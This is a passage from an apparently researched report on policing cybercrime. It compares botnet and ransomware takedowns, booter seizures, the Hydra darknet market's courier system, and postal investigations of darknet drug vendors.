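Groups also try to deter informers by punishing them. At Monsegur's court appearance in August 2011, a prosecutor said such groups retaliated by sending hundreds of pizzas to someone's house or falsely reporting a hostage-taking there so that armed police would storm it. The FBI later moved Monsegur and some of his relatives for their safety. People threatened him in the street, and some harassed him because they wrongly believed he had helped to prosecute Silk Road's operators. Anonymous, the wider hacker movement from which LulzSec came, was more forgiving. In an open letter quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Hacker who turned on 'Anonymous' to get reduced sentence*, it blamed the FBI for threatening to take away his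 children and told him, "We understand, but we were your family too".

Loyalty of that kind can survive a long prison sentence. Hammond, who had already served two years for an earlier hack, wrote from prison that he would still rather be there than in Monsegur's position. Prosecutors told the court that news of Monsegur's cooperation had deterred hackers generally, but gave no figures. Two days after Hammond's arrest, unknown hackers defaced the website of the security company whose network he had been logged in to, and said they were retaliating for the arrests.

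## Emotet, Qakbot and other botnets: arresting operators or seizing servers

Police broke up Shadowcrew, DarkMarket and LulzSec using people on the inside. They often have no such person in a botnet operation, and many botnet operators live in Russia, which does not extradite its own citizens. But operators can control infected computers only through other machines and internet addresses, which police can sometimes seize. Police have done this many times, sometimes with arrests and sometimes without, which allows a rough comparison of how long each approach keeps an operation closed.

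### How police disable a botnet

The malicious software on an infected computer contacts a command server at regular intervals to collect instructions. Its programmers usually build in several server addresses, or a formula that generates new web addresses every day, so that they can switch to another server if they lose one. Larger botnets also have layers of relay computers that hide the real command server. Police have to map these layers and seize most of the machines at once, usually in several countries. If they miss a few, the operators can use the remaining servers to send every infected computer a new list of addresses.

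Mapping a botnet can begin with an operator's carelessness. Lecture slides from Generalstaatsanwaltschaft Frankfurt am Main, the German prosecutors' office that investigated the botnet Emotet, describe one example. Federal police received the address of a server in Brazil that was supplying malicious software to Emotet's victims. Anyone could read the server's logs, and they led to a machine in Germany that was part of Emotet's infrastructure.

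Another method, called sinkholing, redirects infected computers to a server that police or researchers control. For instance, the company that manages a web address the computers contact can change where it leads. The computers stay infected but no longer receive the criminals' instructions. Police can also record the computers' internet addresses and warn the owners.

Sinkholing can also work on a peer-to-peer botnet, in which infected machines pass commands to one another and there is no central server to seize. Each machine keeps a list of others, and investigators can join the network and fill those lists with their own computers. On 31 August 2026 American authorities led a sinkholing operation against Sality, a peer-to-peer botnet that at its peak gave its operator access to as many as a million machines. The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet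 controlling 1m devices* (2026) reports that investigators have linked more than 11 million internet addresses to it.

Sinkholing leaves the malicious software in place, so the operators may recover the computers if they regain a way to reach them. To prevent this, police can send a removal file through the botnet's update system. German police did this to Emotet in 2021, with a file that deleted the malicious software on 25 April, three months after the takeover. In August 2023 the FBI, acting on a judge's warrant, sent computers infected with Qakbot a file that cut them off from the botnet. Neither file removed other malicious software that criminals had already installed through the botnet.

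### Seven operations compared

The seven operations in the table are among the best known since 2014. Their targets include LockBit, which rented out ransomware, and Lumma, an infostealer (a program that copies passwords and other data from infected computers). Neither was strictly a botnet, but both depended on servers, and police and companies attacked them in much the same way as botnets. The counts of servers and arrests come from announcements by police, prosecutors and Microsoft. The dates when targets returned come mostly from security companies.

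| Target | Date of operation | Servers seized or disabled | People arrested at the time | Time until return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gameover Zeus | June 2014 | No total published; infected machines redirected | None | Five to six weeks, as a smaller variant that never regained its size |
| Kelihos | April 2017 | No total published; infected machines redirected | 1 | No known return |
| TrickBot | October 2020 | 120 of 128 known servers | None | Never fully stopped; new campaigns by January 2021 |
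| Emotet | January 2021 | Several hundred | 2 | About ten months |
| Qakbot | August 2023 | 52 | None | Less than four months |
| LockBit | February 2024 | 34 | 2 | Five days |
| Lumma | May 2025 | About 2,300 web addresses; no server total | None | A few weeks |

Kelihos is the best evidence for arresting operators. Companies and researchers disabled versions of this spam botnet in 2011, 2012 and 2013, and each time its operators built another. In April 2017 Spanish police arrested Peter Levashov, a Russian programmer, while he was on holiday in Barcelona, and the FBI began redirecting the infected machines at almost the same time. Kelihos never came back, even after an American judge released Levashov in 2021 with a sentence of time served. The earlier attempts also used technical means against a peer-to-peer network, so it is reasonable to think the arrest made the difference. But investigators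 had years of practice on this botnet by 2017, which may also have helped.

The takedown of Gameover Zeus, by contrast, had a lasting effect without an arrest. The botnet had infected between 500,000 and a million computers, and its operators used it to empty bank accounts and spread the ransomware CryptoLocker. American prosecutors charged a Russian, Evgeniy Bogachev, with running it. The FBI later offered $3 million for information leading to his arrest, but nobody has caught him. Security researchers broke the links between the infected machines and redirected them to a server run under a court order. A simpler variant without the peer-to-peer design appeared in July 2014 but stayed small. Bogachev was free to rebuild the botnet and apparently had the skill. He may have lost partners once his name was public, or he may have found other work.

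Emotet returned despite two arrests. Ukrainian police said the two suspects had kept its servers running, which is skilled work, but the others involved were still free. The removal file had cleaned the old machines, so the operators had to start again from nothing. In November 2021 they began using another gang's botnet, TrickBot, to install a new version of Emotet on the computers TrickBot had infected.

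TrickBot had survived an attack by Microsoft a year earlier because its operators added new servers almost as fast as the company could disable them. The operators shut TrickBot down themselves in early 2022, after police had arrested two of its programmers. By then many of its people were already working with the ransomware group Conti, so the arrests may have had little to do with the decision.

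Authorities seized Qakbot's servers and $8.6 million in cryptocurrency and ended its control of some 700,000 computers, but they arrested no one. That December, less than four months later, Microsoft saw a small number of emails spreading a new version. In 2025 American prosecutors charged Rustam Gallyamov, the man they believe led Qakbot, and said he had continued attacking companies by other means until January of that year.

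Criminals may have done Lumma more lasting damage than the authorities did. The service was busy again within weeks of losing its web addresses. In autumn 2025 unknown people, probably competitors, published what they said were the names and personal details of its main staff. The security company Trend Micro then saw Lumma's activity fall and its customers move to rival products such as StealC. Nobody had arrested the staff, but customers no longer thought it safe to deal with them.

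### LockBit and the attack on a brand

LockBit's five-day figure is misleading because it makes that operation look like the worst failure in the table. LockBit's core staff wrote the ransomware and ran a website where they published data stolen from victims who refused to pay. Separate criminals, called affiliates, broke into the victims' networks and shared the ransoms with LockBit. The business therefore depended on affiliates trusting LockBit with their identities and their money.

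Britain's National Crime Agency led the operation and designed it to undermine that trust. Its officers broke into LockBit's systems, took over the website and used the site's countdown clocks to announce revelations about the gang. Affiliates who logged in found a message, addressed to them by user name, that police had their details. The agency also found data stolen from victims who had paid, although LockBit had promised to delete it.

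LockBit's leader opened a new website on 24 February 2024. In May the British, American and Australian governments named him as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian. The National Crime Agency said LockBit's monthly attacks in Britain had fallen by 73% since February and its active affiliates had dropped from 194 to 69. The agency was measuring its own operation, and some of the missing affiliates went to other ransomware gangs. But the figures fit what happened to Lumma. A service with many customers can replace its servers in days but take much longer to win back the customers.

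### Operation Endgame

European and American police have since moved from single takedowns to a continuing campaign called Operation Endgame. It targets the programs that give criminals initial access to a victim's computer and then install other malicious software, such as ransomware. Many ransomware gangs buy this access from a few suppliers, so police hope that shutting down the suppliers will disrupt all those gangs.

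In the first phase, in May 2024, police arrested three people in Ukraine and one in Armenia, took down more than 100 servers and seized over 2,000 web addresses, according to Fortune (2024). Their targets included the botnets TrickBot, Bumblebee and Smokeloader. Smokeloader's operator, known as Superstar, sold other criminals access to infected machines.

The first phase took away machines and also gave police leads to people, because they seized a database of customers that Superstar had kept. Investigators matched the online names to real people and announced five arrests in April 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Europol Targets Customers of Smokeloader Pay-Per-Install Botnet* (2025). Police searched the homes of other customers or visited them. The customers had used the access to record keystrokes, watch people through webcams, install ransomware and mine cryptocurrency, according to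 The Hacker News' *Europol Arrests Five SmokeLoader Clients* (2025). Some of those called in for questioning cooperated. Customers are easier to reach than operators because there are more of them and many live in countries where police will arrest them.

In May 2025 the campaign targeted malware that Eurojust's *Coordinated action to take down the most dangerous malware variants* (2025) describes as successors to malware police had already taken down. The targets included Qakbot, along with TrickBot and Bumblebee, which were targeted for the second year running. Police took down more than 300 servers and 650 web addresses, and the total cryptocurrency seized since the campaign began reached €21.2 million. They identified 37 suspects and obtained international arrest warrants for 20. German authorities put 18 people on the EU's public list of most wanted fugitives.

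Police publish names mainly when they cannot make an arrest. A named suspect has trouble travelling, opening accounts or finding partners. But naming suspects also warns them to stay at home. Levashov might not have gone to Barcelona if American prosecutors had announced their new charges against him first.

The third large phase, in November 2025, took down 1,025 servers used by the infostealer Rhadamanthys, the remote-control program VenomRAT and the botnet Elysium. Eurojust's *Authorities continue to protect citizens from cybercriminals during major malware operation* (2025) reports the arrest of VenomRAT's main suspect in Greece and the discovery of login details for more than 100,000 cryptocurrency wallets that the thieves had not yet emptied. DanaBot, a target in May, was active again by then, according to TechRadar's *Operation Endgame 3.0 push takes down more cybercrime servers, disrupting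 criminal gangs*.

In June 2026 police disabled 326 servers and 142 web addresses used by StealC and two other programs, SocGholish and Amadey. Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026) mentions no arrests, and StealC's operators evidently kept setting up new servers. Politie's *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk* (2026), a Dutch police statement from 12 November, reports that officers had watched for new StealC servers since then and removed 102 of them, 80 of which were removed by the Dutch. Police who do this no longer expect one raid to end an operation and are trying to make each new server cost more than it earns.

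The rest of the November 2026 phase targeted CastleRAT, another remote-control program, and Gootloader, which criminals spread through fake legal documents on hacked websites. Police cleaned 681 of those sites. *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (Otto, 2026) reports that the US Department of Justice links Gootloader to ransomware attacks on at least 44 American victims and losses of about $28.8 million since 2018. Dutch police say they also took investigative steps against Gootloader's main suspect, but do not report an arrest.

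The announcements from these phases total nearly 2,000 servers and ten arrests, five of them of customers. Several targets came back, and police acted against them again. These repeated operations may still be worthwhile, since the operators lose income and stolen data each time, and victims learn that criminals have their passwords. Nobody has published a measurement of how much ransomware the campaign has prevented.

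### Measuring the effect on DDoS-for-hire

Researchers have better measurements for booters, which sell distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks. Each attack floods a target with traffic from many machines and leaves traces that outsiders can count. In December 2018 police seized the web addresses of 15 large booters and announced three arrests. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) found that three days later one of the seized booters had a new address among the world's million most visited sites, where customers' old passwords still worked.

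A larger operation began on 14 December 2022, when the FBI seized 49 web addresses belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating. American authorities charged six people, and British police arrested an 18-year-old. On 5 May 2023 police seized 13 more addresses belonging to 11 booters, nine of which had already lost addresses in December. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) tracks the effects. Some of the researchers had helped the police by testing and ranking the booters beforehand, so they had no obvious reason to understate the effects.

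Of the 48 booters seized in December, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 seized in May came back, half of them within 42 hours. The operators had learned from the first seizure. The nine whose sites police seized twice typically had a new site running an hour after registering its address, and fewer operators used American registration companies. Customers were slower to return, and visits to the reopened sites were 80 to 90% below what the old ones had received.

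Vu and colleagues measured the attacks themselves with four sets of data. Two came from networks of honeypots, decoy systems that attract intruders so researchers can study them. These honeypots imitated the badly configured machines that booters use to amplify their traffic. The third set came from Netscout, a company that helps customers block attacks, and the fourth from the attack totals that booters advertise on their websites. The data covered two years and included 4.6 million attack records from one honeypot network and 9.8 million from the other.

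The researchers then used negative binomial regression, a statistical method for counts that vary a lot, to estimate how far weekly attacks fell below the number expected from the trend and the season. A coefficient *b* means that attacks changed by a factor of *e*^*b*. For the December seizures, the coefficient was −0.499 in one honeypot network's data, a fall of about 39%, and −0.564 in the other's, a fall of about 43%. Attacks fell by about 16% in Netscout's count of the type that booters mostly sell, and by 13% in the booters' own totals. All four results were statistically significant, but the 39% fall could plausibly have been anywhere between 3% and 62%. In every dataset, attacks recovered within about six weeks. The May seizures had no significant effect.

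Even six weeks may overstate the takedown's effect, because attacks often decrease around Christmas. Under the same model, the first honeypot network shows a drop of about 37% at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown, and Netscout's data shows a drop slightly larger than the one a year later. The other honeypot network shows no such drop in 2021. Vu and colleagues therefore treat their estimate as an upper limit on the takedown's effect.

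The study cannot separate the effect of arrests from the effect of seizures. The December wave included arrests and had a measurable effect. The researchers report no new arrests in the May wave, which had no measurable effect. But the May wave was also much smaller, came at a different time of year and hit mostly operators who had already shown they would rebuild. The two largest booters, which accounted for over half of the attacks that booters advertised, survived both waves.

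Warnings have done at least as well in one respect. Between December 2017 and June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on search advertisements telling people who looked for booters that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. Vu and colleagues summarise an earlier study, which found that attacks on British targets stopped growing for those six months while attacks on other countries kept rising. The other countries served as a rough comparison group, so this evidence is stronger than a before-and-after count. The effect disappeared soon after the advertisements stopped, and similar campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed results. Many booter customers are teenagers who do not know they are breaking the law, so a warning that works on them might not deter a ransomware gang.

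During the 2022 operation the same agency also set up fake booters that warned anyone who registered. They received 7,001 visits in two months but were mostly inactive after a week. The wider campaign seems to have changed some users' attitudes. On Hack Forums, a large hacking site, Vu and colleagues found more fear of arrest than five years earlier, when users had mostly mocked the British police as incompetent, though the number of such posts was small.

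### Crimenetwork and the replacement operator

Crimenetwork reopened a few days after its administrator was arrested. It was a German-language market for drugs, stolen data and forged documents, with more than 100,000 users and over 100 sellers. German police shut it down in December 2024 and arrested the administrator, who was later sentenced to seven years and ten months, according to CyberMaterial's *Police shut down relaunched Crimenetwork*. Someone else then built new servers and reopened the market under the same name.

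The relaunched Crimenetwork lasted until 6 May 2026, when Spanish police arrested a 35-year-old German at his home in Mallorca. According to Help Net Security's *Police take down relaunched criminal marketplace with 22,000 users*, which draws on a statement by Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA), the market had more than 22,000 users and over 100 sellers, and had earned its operator over €3.6 million in fees and commissions. Police secured about €194,000 of assets.

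That description is generous for a market that ran for about seventeen months. The new operator had attracted roughly as many sellers as the old one, but only about a fifth as many users. Like the LockBit operation, the first arrest therefore drove away many customers, but someone else could still profit.

The name had also survived earlier arrests. In May 2019 police arrested the administrator of the forum crimenetwork.co as he entered Germany, and seized the site. In June 2020 more than 1,400 officers searched 232 places used by its customers and made 32 arrests. According to Niederlausitz aktuell, a local German news site, that forum had replaced crimenetwork.biz, which had closed.

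### How much difference an arrest makes

Arrests are likely to disrupt a botnet for longer than server seizures. Anyone with money can rent another server, but few people can write a peer-to-peer botnet or keep one running. An arrested operator can hand over passwords and names, as Hansa's administrators did. Other people in the trade may also decide the income is no longer worth the risk. After the 2022 booter seizures, 23 of the 48 operators never reopened, and one told his customers the business had become too risky.

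The main argument against arresting operators is that others replace them. Vu and colleagues suggest that in a large criminal market, arresting one operator mostly helps competitors. A successor needs less skill to run a market like Crimenetwork than to run a botnet, because the software is familiar and the sellers are already looking for a new place to sell. Arresting the wrong person in a larger group also achieves little, as the two Emotet arrests suggest. Police cannot arrest someone like Bogachev while he stays in a country that will not hand him over.

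It is impossible to tell from the evidence how much arrests and server seizures each matter, because police usually do both at the same time. Between July 2025 and January 2026, for example, police in 72 countries and territories arrested 94 people and took down more than 45,000 internet addresses and servers in one operation, according to INTERPOL's *45,000 malicious IP addresses taken down in international cyber operation* (2026). Cases with arrests also differ from those without, since police catch the operators who live within reach or take holidays abroad, and those operators may run weaker groups to begin with. The studies of Hansa's sellers could not separate causes cleanly either.

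On balance, seizing servers usually stops an operation for days or months, and arresting someone adds much more only if that person is hard to replace. Kelihos is the clearest example, but it is one case, and Gameover Zeus shows that a thorough technical takeover sometimes works as well without an arrest. The LockBit and booter sites were back within days, but most of their customers stayed away, which suggests that police should count customers as carefully as servers.

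## Hydra: a drug market built on couriers who knew little

Hydra, a Russian-language darknet market, relied on thousands of couriers who, unlike a skilled botnet operator, were easy to replace. It ran from 2015 until April 2022, even though Russian police constantly caught couriers. The average darknet drug market lasts 232 days, according to *A Narcotics Everything Store*, a Vital City essay by Alex Knorre, who co-wrote an academic study of Hydra. Hydra lasted about eleven times as long, which makes it the strongest counterexample to the idea that hidden operations fail because of the people who work for them.

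Hydra was also far larger than the Western markets. German police counted 17 million customer accounts and 19,000 seller accounts when they closed it, according to The Moscow Times (2022). *Breaking Klad* (Daly and Shortis, 2024), an investigation based partly on interviews with people in the trade, puts the number of active shops at 4,500 or more. Each shop was a separate business that hired its own couriers and paid Hydra rent and commission. In April 2020, Knorre and his colleagues found more than 417,000 packages on offer in about 1,100 cities, towns and villages.

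### From the laboratory to the park

Hydra's sellers used dead drops, hiding places where a courier leaves goods for a buyer to collect without the two meeting, whereas Western darknet sellers mostly send drugs by post. Daly and Shortis suggest that dead drops suited Russia because the post was unreliable and heavily monitored, and street dealing exposed buyers to police and robbers. An earlier market, RAMP, had made dead drops faster by letting sellers hide packages before anyone ordered them, so a buyer could pay and collect within hours.

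The shop owner bought drugs in bulk or paid a chemist to make them. A wholesale courier moved the load between regions by car, train or plane. A warehouse keeper stored it in a rented garage or home, divided it into packages of perhaps 100 to 200 grams, and usually buried them on the edge of a town. A clerk working online for the shop then sent a street courier the location of one package.

The street courier dug it up, divided it into single purchases if the warehouse keeper had not already done so, and hid them around the city. For each one, the courier uploaded coordinates, photographs and written directions. The buyer paid in bitcoin, received the directions and went to look for the package. The market held the payment until the buyer was satisfied. Some sellers collected their profits as vacuum-sealed cash that a courier had buried, according to OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists.

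Nobody in this chain needed to know anyone else's name. Buyers and couriers did not know each other, and neither knew the shop owner. Street couriers dealt with the clerk through a chat account. Clerks and warehouse keepers knew more about how the shop worked because they were in regular contact with its managers, but this too could happen online. One shop owner told Daly and Shortis that he had little idea who his 40 couriers in two cities were, though he had gathered from colleagues that most were men in their twenties.

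### Deposits, pay and beatings

Shops advertised for couriers on the markets, on the messaging app Telegram and in street graffiti. Many couriers had started as customers. A lawyer who defends them said most were between 18 and 25 and wanted money to leave home, pay off debts, feed a drug habit or buy things like phones. Shops usually took a small deposit from new couriers to discourage them from stealing the drugs. Those who couldn't afford it sent photographs of their identity documents instead. Shops demanded large deposits from wholesale couriers and warehouse keepers, and often chose warehouse keepers from their most trusted street couriers.

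The pay was good by Russian standards. In interviews published in 2024, after Hydra had closed, a former courier described earning 800 to 1,000 rubles ($8.50 to $10.70) for each package hidden. At ten to fifteen packages a day, that came to about 50,000 rubles a week, more than double the average wage. In 2018, a courier for a Hydra shop earned about 300 rubles a package. Warehouse keepers could make up to 2 million rubles a month.

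Shops fined couriers whose packages went missing. One courier in Kyrgyzstan, where the system has spread, said the shop deducted the fine from their wages. If a shop suspected theft, it might hire enforcers, known as "sportsmen". The enforcers traced couriers through their identity documents or sent them to collect a package and ambushed them. They filmed the beatings to warn others. Some Telegram groups have as many as 2,000 of these videos. At least one courier died of the injuries.

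### How many went to prison

Couriers spent hours outdoors carrying drugs, with photographs of hiding places on their phones. Police patrolled the popular spots, and some officers waited at the edges of cities for people with shovels.

Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, about 117,000 of its 467,000 prisoners, or a quarter, were serving sentences for drug offences. Courts jailed 3,605 teenagers for such offences between 2013 and 2020. Arseny Levinson, a lawyer who runs a legal aid service, found in official statistics that more than half of those convicted of drug trafficking were 18 to 25. Sentences of five to ten years are common, and one courier caught at 18 got thirteen. The prison totals also include buyers and ordinary street dealers, so they give only a rough idea of how many couriers police caught.

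The shops could absorb these losses. A large shop on Kraken, one of Hydra's successors, had 300 employees. Its owner said that three couriers and a chemist were under arrest at the time. Another owner estimated that police broke up five or six of the thousands of shops each year and almost never caught the owners.

### Why an arrested courier seldom led upward

A captured courier could give police a phone, some unsold packages, a clerk's nickname and the place where the last bulk package had been. Whoever had buried that package was gone by the time the clerk sent its location, so officers who watched a hiding place would catch the next person down the chain when he came to collect. Arrests higher up also tended to lead police to people lower down. Daly and Shortis call wholesale couriers vulnerable links because police who catch one can take control of his drops and arrest the staff who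 come for the drugs.

Compartmentalisation therefore protected the shop owners well against informants. A Hydra courier who wanted a deal with police could not put them in direct contact with the person in charge, which the moderator Scout had done at Silk Road.

But Russian police may not have tried very hard. They could meet their arrest quotas with couriers and buyers. Many people told Daly and Shortis that shops bribed officers, and a former clerk said his shop had paid police to release one of its most efficient couriers. A lawyer knew an investigator in the Interior Ministry's cybercrime unit who had never been asked to help with a darknet drug case. Knorre sees no sign that Russian police tried to close Hydra. Hydra's seven years in operation are therefore weak evidence of how well compartmentalisation would withstand a determined investigation.

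Russian police did sometimes catch a shop's leaders. In December 2024 a court near Moscow sentenced Stanislav Moiseyev to life in prison and convicted 15 accomplices. Prosecutors said the group had operated in Russia and Belarus from 2015 to October 2018, according to The Moscow Times (2024). Moiseyev was a leader of XTC, a major seller on Hydra, according to Meduza's *Alexey Baykov, co-founder of Hydra, the world’s largest online drug market* (2026). The Record reported at the time that state news agencies, citing anonymous officials, had called him Hydra's founder, a mistake Meduza blames on the court's press office. A court later cut his sentence to 23 years.

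RAMP had perfected the dead drop, hiding packages in parks, but some of its senior traffickers were still caught. This was partly why it lost ground to Hydra by 2017.

### What the secrecy cost

A shop that doesn't know its couriers can't easily tell when they are lying. If a buyer complained of finding nothing, the courier might have kept the drugs, given poor directions or chosen a bad spot. The buyer might also be lying, or a thief might have got there first. Russians call these thieves "seagulls", and some followed couriers and emptied each hiding place after they left. Hydra had to provide reviews and a system for settling disputes, and to fine unreliable sellers. It also sold online classes for couriers, and some shops paid a mentor to train new ones.

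Few couriers stayed long. The owner with 40 couriers had only one person left from a year earlier. When couriers disappeared, he couldn't tell whether they had overdosed, run off with the drugs or gone to prison. Clerks stole too. One admitted to secretly taking a cut of the bitcoin payments, and he left unharmed after the shop accused him.

Drug prices help explain how shops could afford all this. In 2024, according to one owner, a shop paid about 700 rubles for a gram of mephedrone, the most popular stimulant, and sold it for at least 2,300. After paying the courier, the shop had at least 600 rubles left to cover the market's commission, other staff and losses. In some Siberian cities, a gram sold for 6,000 rubles.

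Shops that collected couriers' identity documents to protect against theft also made those couriers less anonymous. If police obtained a shop's file of names, they could use it to find the couriers, but it would not lead them to the owner.

### The servers in Germany

Hydra's operators kept its servers in Germany, where German police, but not Russian police, could seize them. The Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) and ZIT, the cybercrime office of the Frankfurt prosecutors, began investigating in August 2021 with several American agencies, according to INCIBE's *BKA and German ZIT shut down Hydra*. On 5 April 2022 they seized all 55 servers and 543 bitcoins worth about €23 million. ZIT and the BKA announced the operation in *Illegaler Darknet-Marktplatz „Hydra Market“ abgeschaltet* (2022).

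After an investigation of about eight months, German police closed a market that years of courier arrests had barely affected. They still did not know who ran it. DNStats' *German BKA seized Hydra Market Domain* (2022) reproduces a statement that describes the operators and administrators as unknown.

In the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Dmitry Olegovich Pavlov*, American prosecutors charged one person, a 30-year-old Russian, with conspiring to launder money and distribute drugs, and accused him of administering Hydra's servers. Pavlov told the BBC that his company had the proper licences and only rented out servers. Russian police arrested him within about a week of the seizure, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Arrests Alleged Co-Founder of World's Largest Darknet Marketplace* (2022).

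### Old acquaintances at the top

Hydra also had a large central staff. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *В Перми одного из основателей наркоплатформы Hydra осудили на десять лет* (2026) lists 15 units, including finance, IT, security and personnel. Some of Hydra's alleged leaders, unlike its couriers, had known one another for years.

Svetov (2026) summarises the case against them in *Десять лет колонии*, an article for the Russian state broadcaster RT. Pavlov made a deal with investigators and told them that someone called NoName had commissioned the site. Some Russian media have identified NoName as Alexey Baykov, from Khabarovsk in Russia's far east. Pavlov received six years in November 2024. Boris Gubko, a contractor who maintained the servers under Pavlov, insisted that he didn't know what was on them, and received 21 years. The difference shows how much a suspect near the centre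 could gain by cooperating, although Gubko may also have had less to tell.

Police arrested Baykov at his Moscow home in spring 2024, two years after Pavlov's arrest. It is unclear how much Pavlov's account helped them. On 17 November 2026 a court in Perm convicted Baykov of creating a criminal organisation, laundering money and assisting more than 500 drug offences. He had also made a deal, and he received ten years instead of the 18 prosecutors wanted. Before the sentencing, an unidentified person published confidential case records on the darknet and accused Baykov of paying law enforcement officers 600 million rubles in bribes. Meduza reports the accusation, which remains unproven.

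Investigators believe that Baykov ran two drug forums with a businessman, Alexey Kornienko, before they founded Hydra. At 19, Baykov had been convicted in Khabarovsk, along with friends, of using stolen bank cards. A man with the same name as Hydra's alleged accountant, Vladimir Verevkin, was a defendant in that case. Roman Savonin, who allegedly handled Hydra's currency exchanges, also comes from Khabarovsk. Petrov (2026) reports in *В наркотическом вреду* that the three suspects still at large may have been a furniture dealer, a carpenter and a former IT specialist at Khabarovsk city hall.

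Some of the market's early leaders also involved their families. According to court papers described in *«Отредактировала 100 статей о наркотиках»* (Svetov, 2026), one supplied the market with internet addresses from his father's company and asked his girlfriend to edit articles about making amphetamine. People with ties like these can identify one another to police in a way that a street courier cannot. Verevkin left Russia in 2022 after police detained Pavlov and Gubko.

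### The shops moved on

Hydra never reopened under its own name, but its shops and couriers soon moved to other markets. By 2024 four main successors, Mega, Kraken, Blacksprut and OMG! OMG!, were using the same dead-drop system, and former Hydra staff reportedly ran Kraken. The owner with 40 couriers had moved from Hydra to Telegram and then to Kraken. Daly and Shortis counted more than 5,000 shops on Kraken and Mega alone. TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency, put the revenue of Russian darknet markets at about $1.5 billion at the end of 2023, close to the $1.7 billion estimated for Hydra in 2021.

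The courier system appears to have continued into 2026. In November, Meduza described Baykov's ten-year sentence as one that courts usually give to low-level dealers. That same month, more than four years after the market closed, a court in Tatarstan sentenced thirteen Hydra workers to prison, according to Tatar-inform's *Суд вынес приговор татарстанским участникам крупной даркнет-наркоплощадки Hydra* (2026).

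Arrest totals are therefore a poor measure of how close police are to an operation. Russian police could imprison large numbers of couriers because couriers were visible, but a shop could replace each one by posting another advertisement. Hydra depended on a few dozen servers and a small group of people who knew one another, and it closed once police seized the servers. The shops could keep trading without Hydra's servers or founders if they found another website and more young people willing to hide packages.

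## Darknet vendors caught through the post

Western darknet sellers mostly use the post, so they don't have to find and trust couriers as Hydra's shops did, but they hand the drugs to an organisation that keeps records and works with the police. Tor and encryption don't hide a parcel. Someone has to pack it, pay the postage and drop it off, and it needs a working delivery address.

Investigators can learn a lot from the outside of a parcel. The postmark or tracking number shows where it entered the mail, and often when. The postage may lead to a bank card, or to an account with a company that resells stamps and labels. The wrapping may have fingerprints on it. The return address is often false, but if a seller keeps using the same invented business name, inspectors can use it to recognise his other parcels.

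### From an odd parcel to an arrest

Some investigations start when a customs officer or postal inspector notices a suspicious parcel. Lynch writes in the Silk Road appeal judgment that the American government first learned of the site in 2011, after officers at O'Hare airport in Chicago intercepted drugs in parcels from abroad. The subtitle of *I helped catch Silk Road boss Ross Ulbricht* traces Jared Der-Yeghiayan's part in the case to "one little pill". Agents needed two more years and other evidence to identify the man who ran the site.

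American customs officers have wide powers to open parcels from abroad, but postal inspectors generally need a warrant or the addressee's permission to open a sealed parcel posted within the country. They often have a trained dog sniff the parcel first, because a judge may accept the dog's reaction as grounds for a warrant. Police Magazine (2017) describes an Ohio fentanyl case in which a Homeland Security agent and a postal inspector worked with a dog.

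Undercover officers connect parcels with a particular seller by buying from that seller. They usually pay in cryptocurrency and give an address that police control, so they know which account sent the parcel. They tend to buy more than once. A complaint from the US Department of Justice (2014) against a man accused of selling on Silk Road as CaliGirl describes eight test purchases, six of them arranged outside the site through an encrypted messaging program. Another complaint (US Department of Justice, 2021) lists thirteen test purchases from one seller. Repeated purchases let a laboratory check what the seller is really supplying and give investigators several parcels to compare.

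Agents made three purchases from a seller called Etiking after a woman in Florida died of an overdose. Her fiancé, who had survived the same drugs, told the agents where he had bought them. According to an affidavit from the US Department of Justice (2017), the three parcels had similar packaging, the same return address in Houston and labels printed through an online postage service. Customers of such services often pay a monthly subscription, so police may be able to ask the company for account records.

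Once investigators know what a seller's parcels look like, they can watch for the person who posts them. Reason's *How a Blue Butterfly Stamp Brought Down One of the Dark Web's...* describes how this worked with the AlphaBay account HumboldtFarms. Michael Farber, who was accused of running it, allegedly sold nearly $7 million worth of drugs under two names. Agents bought a quarter of an ounce of marijuana and noticed that the parcel had decorative stamps, although people who send many parcels usually print their postage. In March 2017 they asked staff at a post office in Glendale, California, to look out for large batches with the same two stamps, and a batch arrived a week later.

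For several months postal staff noted the return addresses and used camera footage to record who dropped off the parcels. Police stopped the men who dropped them off to learn their names but did not arrest them. Investigators then matched the footage to Farber's friends on social media. Besides the evidence from the stamps, agents had first come across Farber's name on mailing labels in a raid on a Boston drug laboratory. They had also connected him to an older seller account using data from Silk Road's server and information from a man who exchanged bitcoin for cash. Prosecutors charged five people.

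The person expecting a parcel is easier to find than the sender, but police may have to show that the person knew what was inside. In a controlled delivery, they let an intercepted parcel go forward under surveillance to see who collects it. Wellsville Regional News (2020) describes a controlled delivery in Hamburg, New York, in December 2018. Inspectors had already found three parcels addressed to the same man, one from Germany and two from California, that tested positive for cocaine or heroin. When a fourth arrived, an undercover postal inspector delivered it to him with his other mail.

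Controlled deliveries mostly catch buyers, though some buyers resell. Der-Yeghiayan also identified sellers. While he controlled Nomad Bloodbath's Silk Road account, he pretended to be leaving the site and selling off his stock of plastic skulls. Sellers who wanted a skull gave him their real names and addresses.

Investigators usually finish by searching the suspect's home for the drugs, packaging and computers linked to the parcels. The US Department of Justice's *Law Enforcement Seize Record Amounts of Illegal Drugs* describes a case against a group that sold counterfeit Adderall, a prescription stimulant. Officers searching in New York and New Jersey found nearly 80,000 pills, two industrial pill presses and more than $330,000.

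### The case against CaliPlugMike

A tax agent's sworn statement in *Criminal Complaint* (Fitzpatrick, 2021) shows most clearly how one clue leads to the next. The agent accused Jonathan Turrentine, of Sacramento, of selling counterfeit pills, LSD, marijuana and other drugs on Empire Market under the name CaliPlugMike. Prosecutors still had to prove these allegations.

In April 2018, an agent identified Turrentine as a possible darknet seller. That November, postal inspectors in Sacramento noticed what they called anomalies on a parcel addressed to him from Houston. A dog reacted to it, and agents took it to his address the same morning. Turrentine said he wasn't expecting anything but let them open it. It held about 5,000 counterfeit tablets of Xanax, a sedative.

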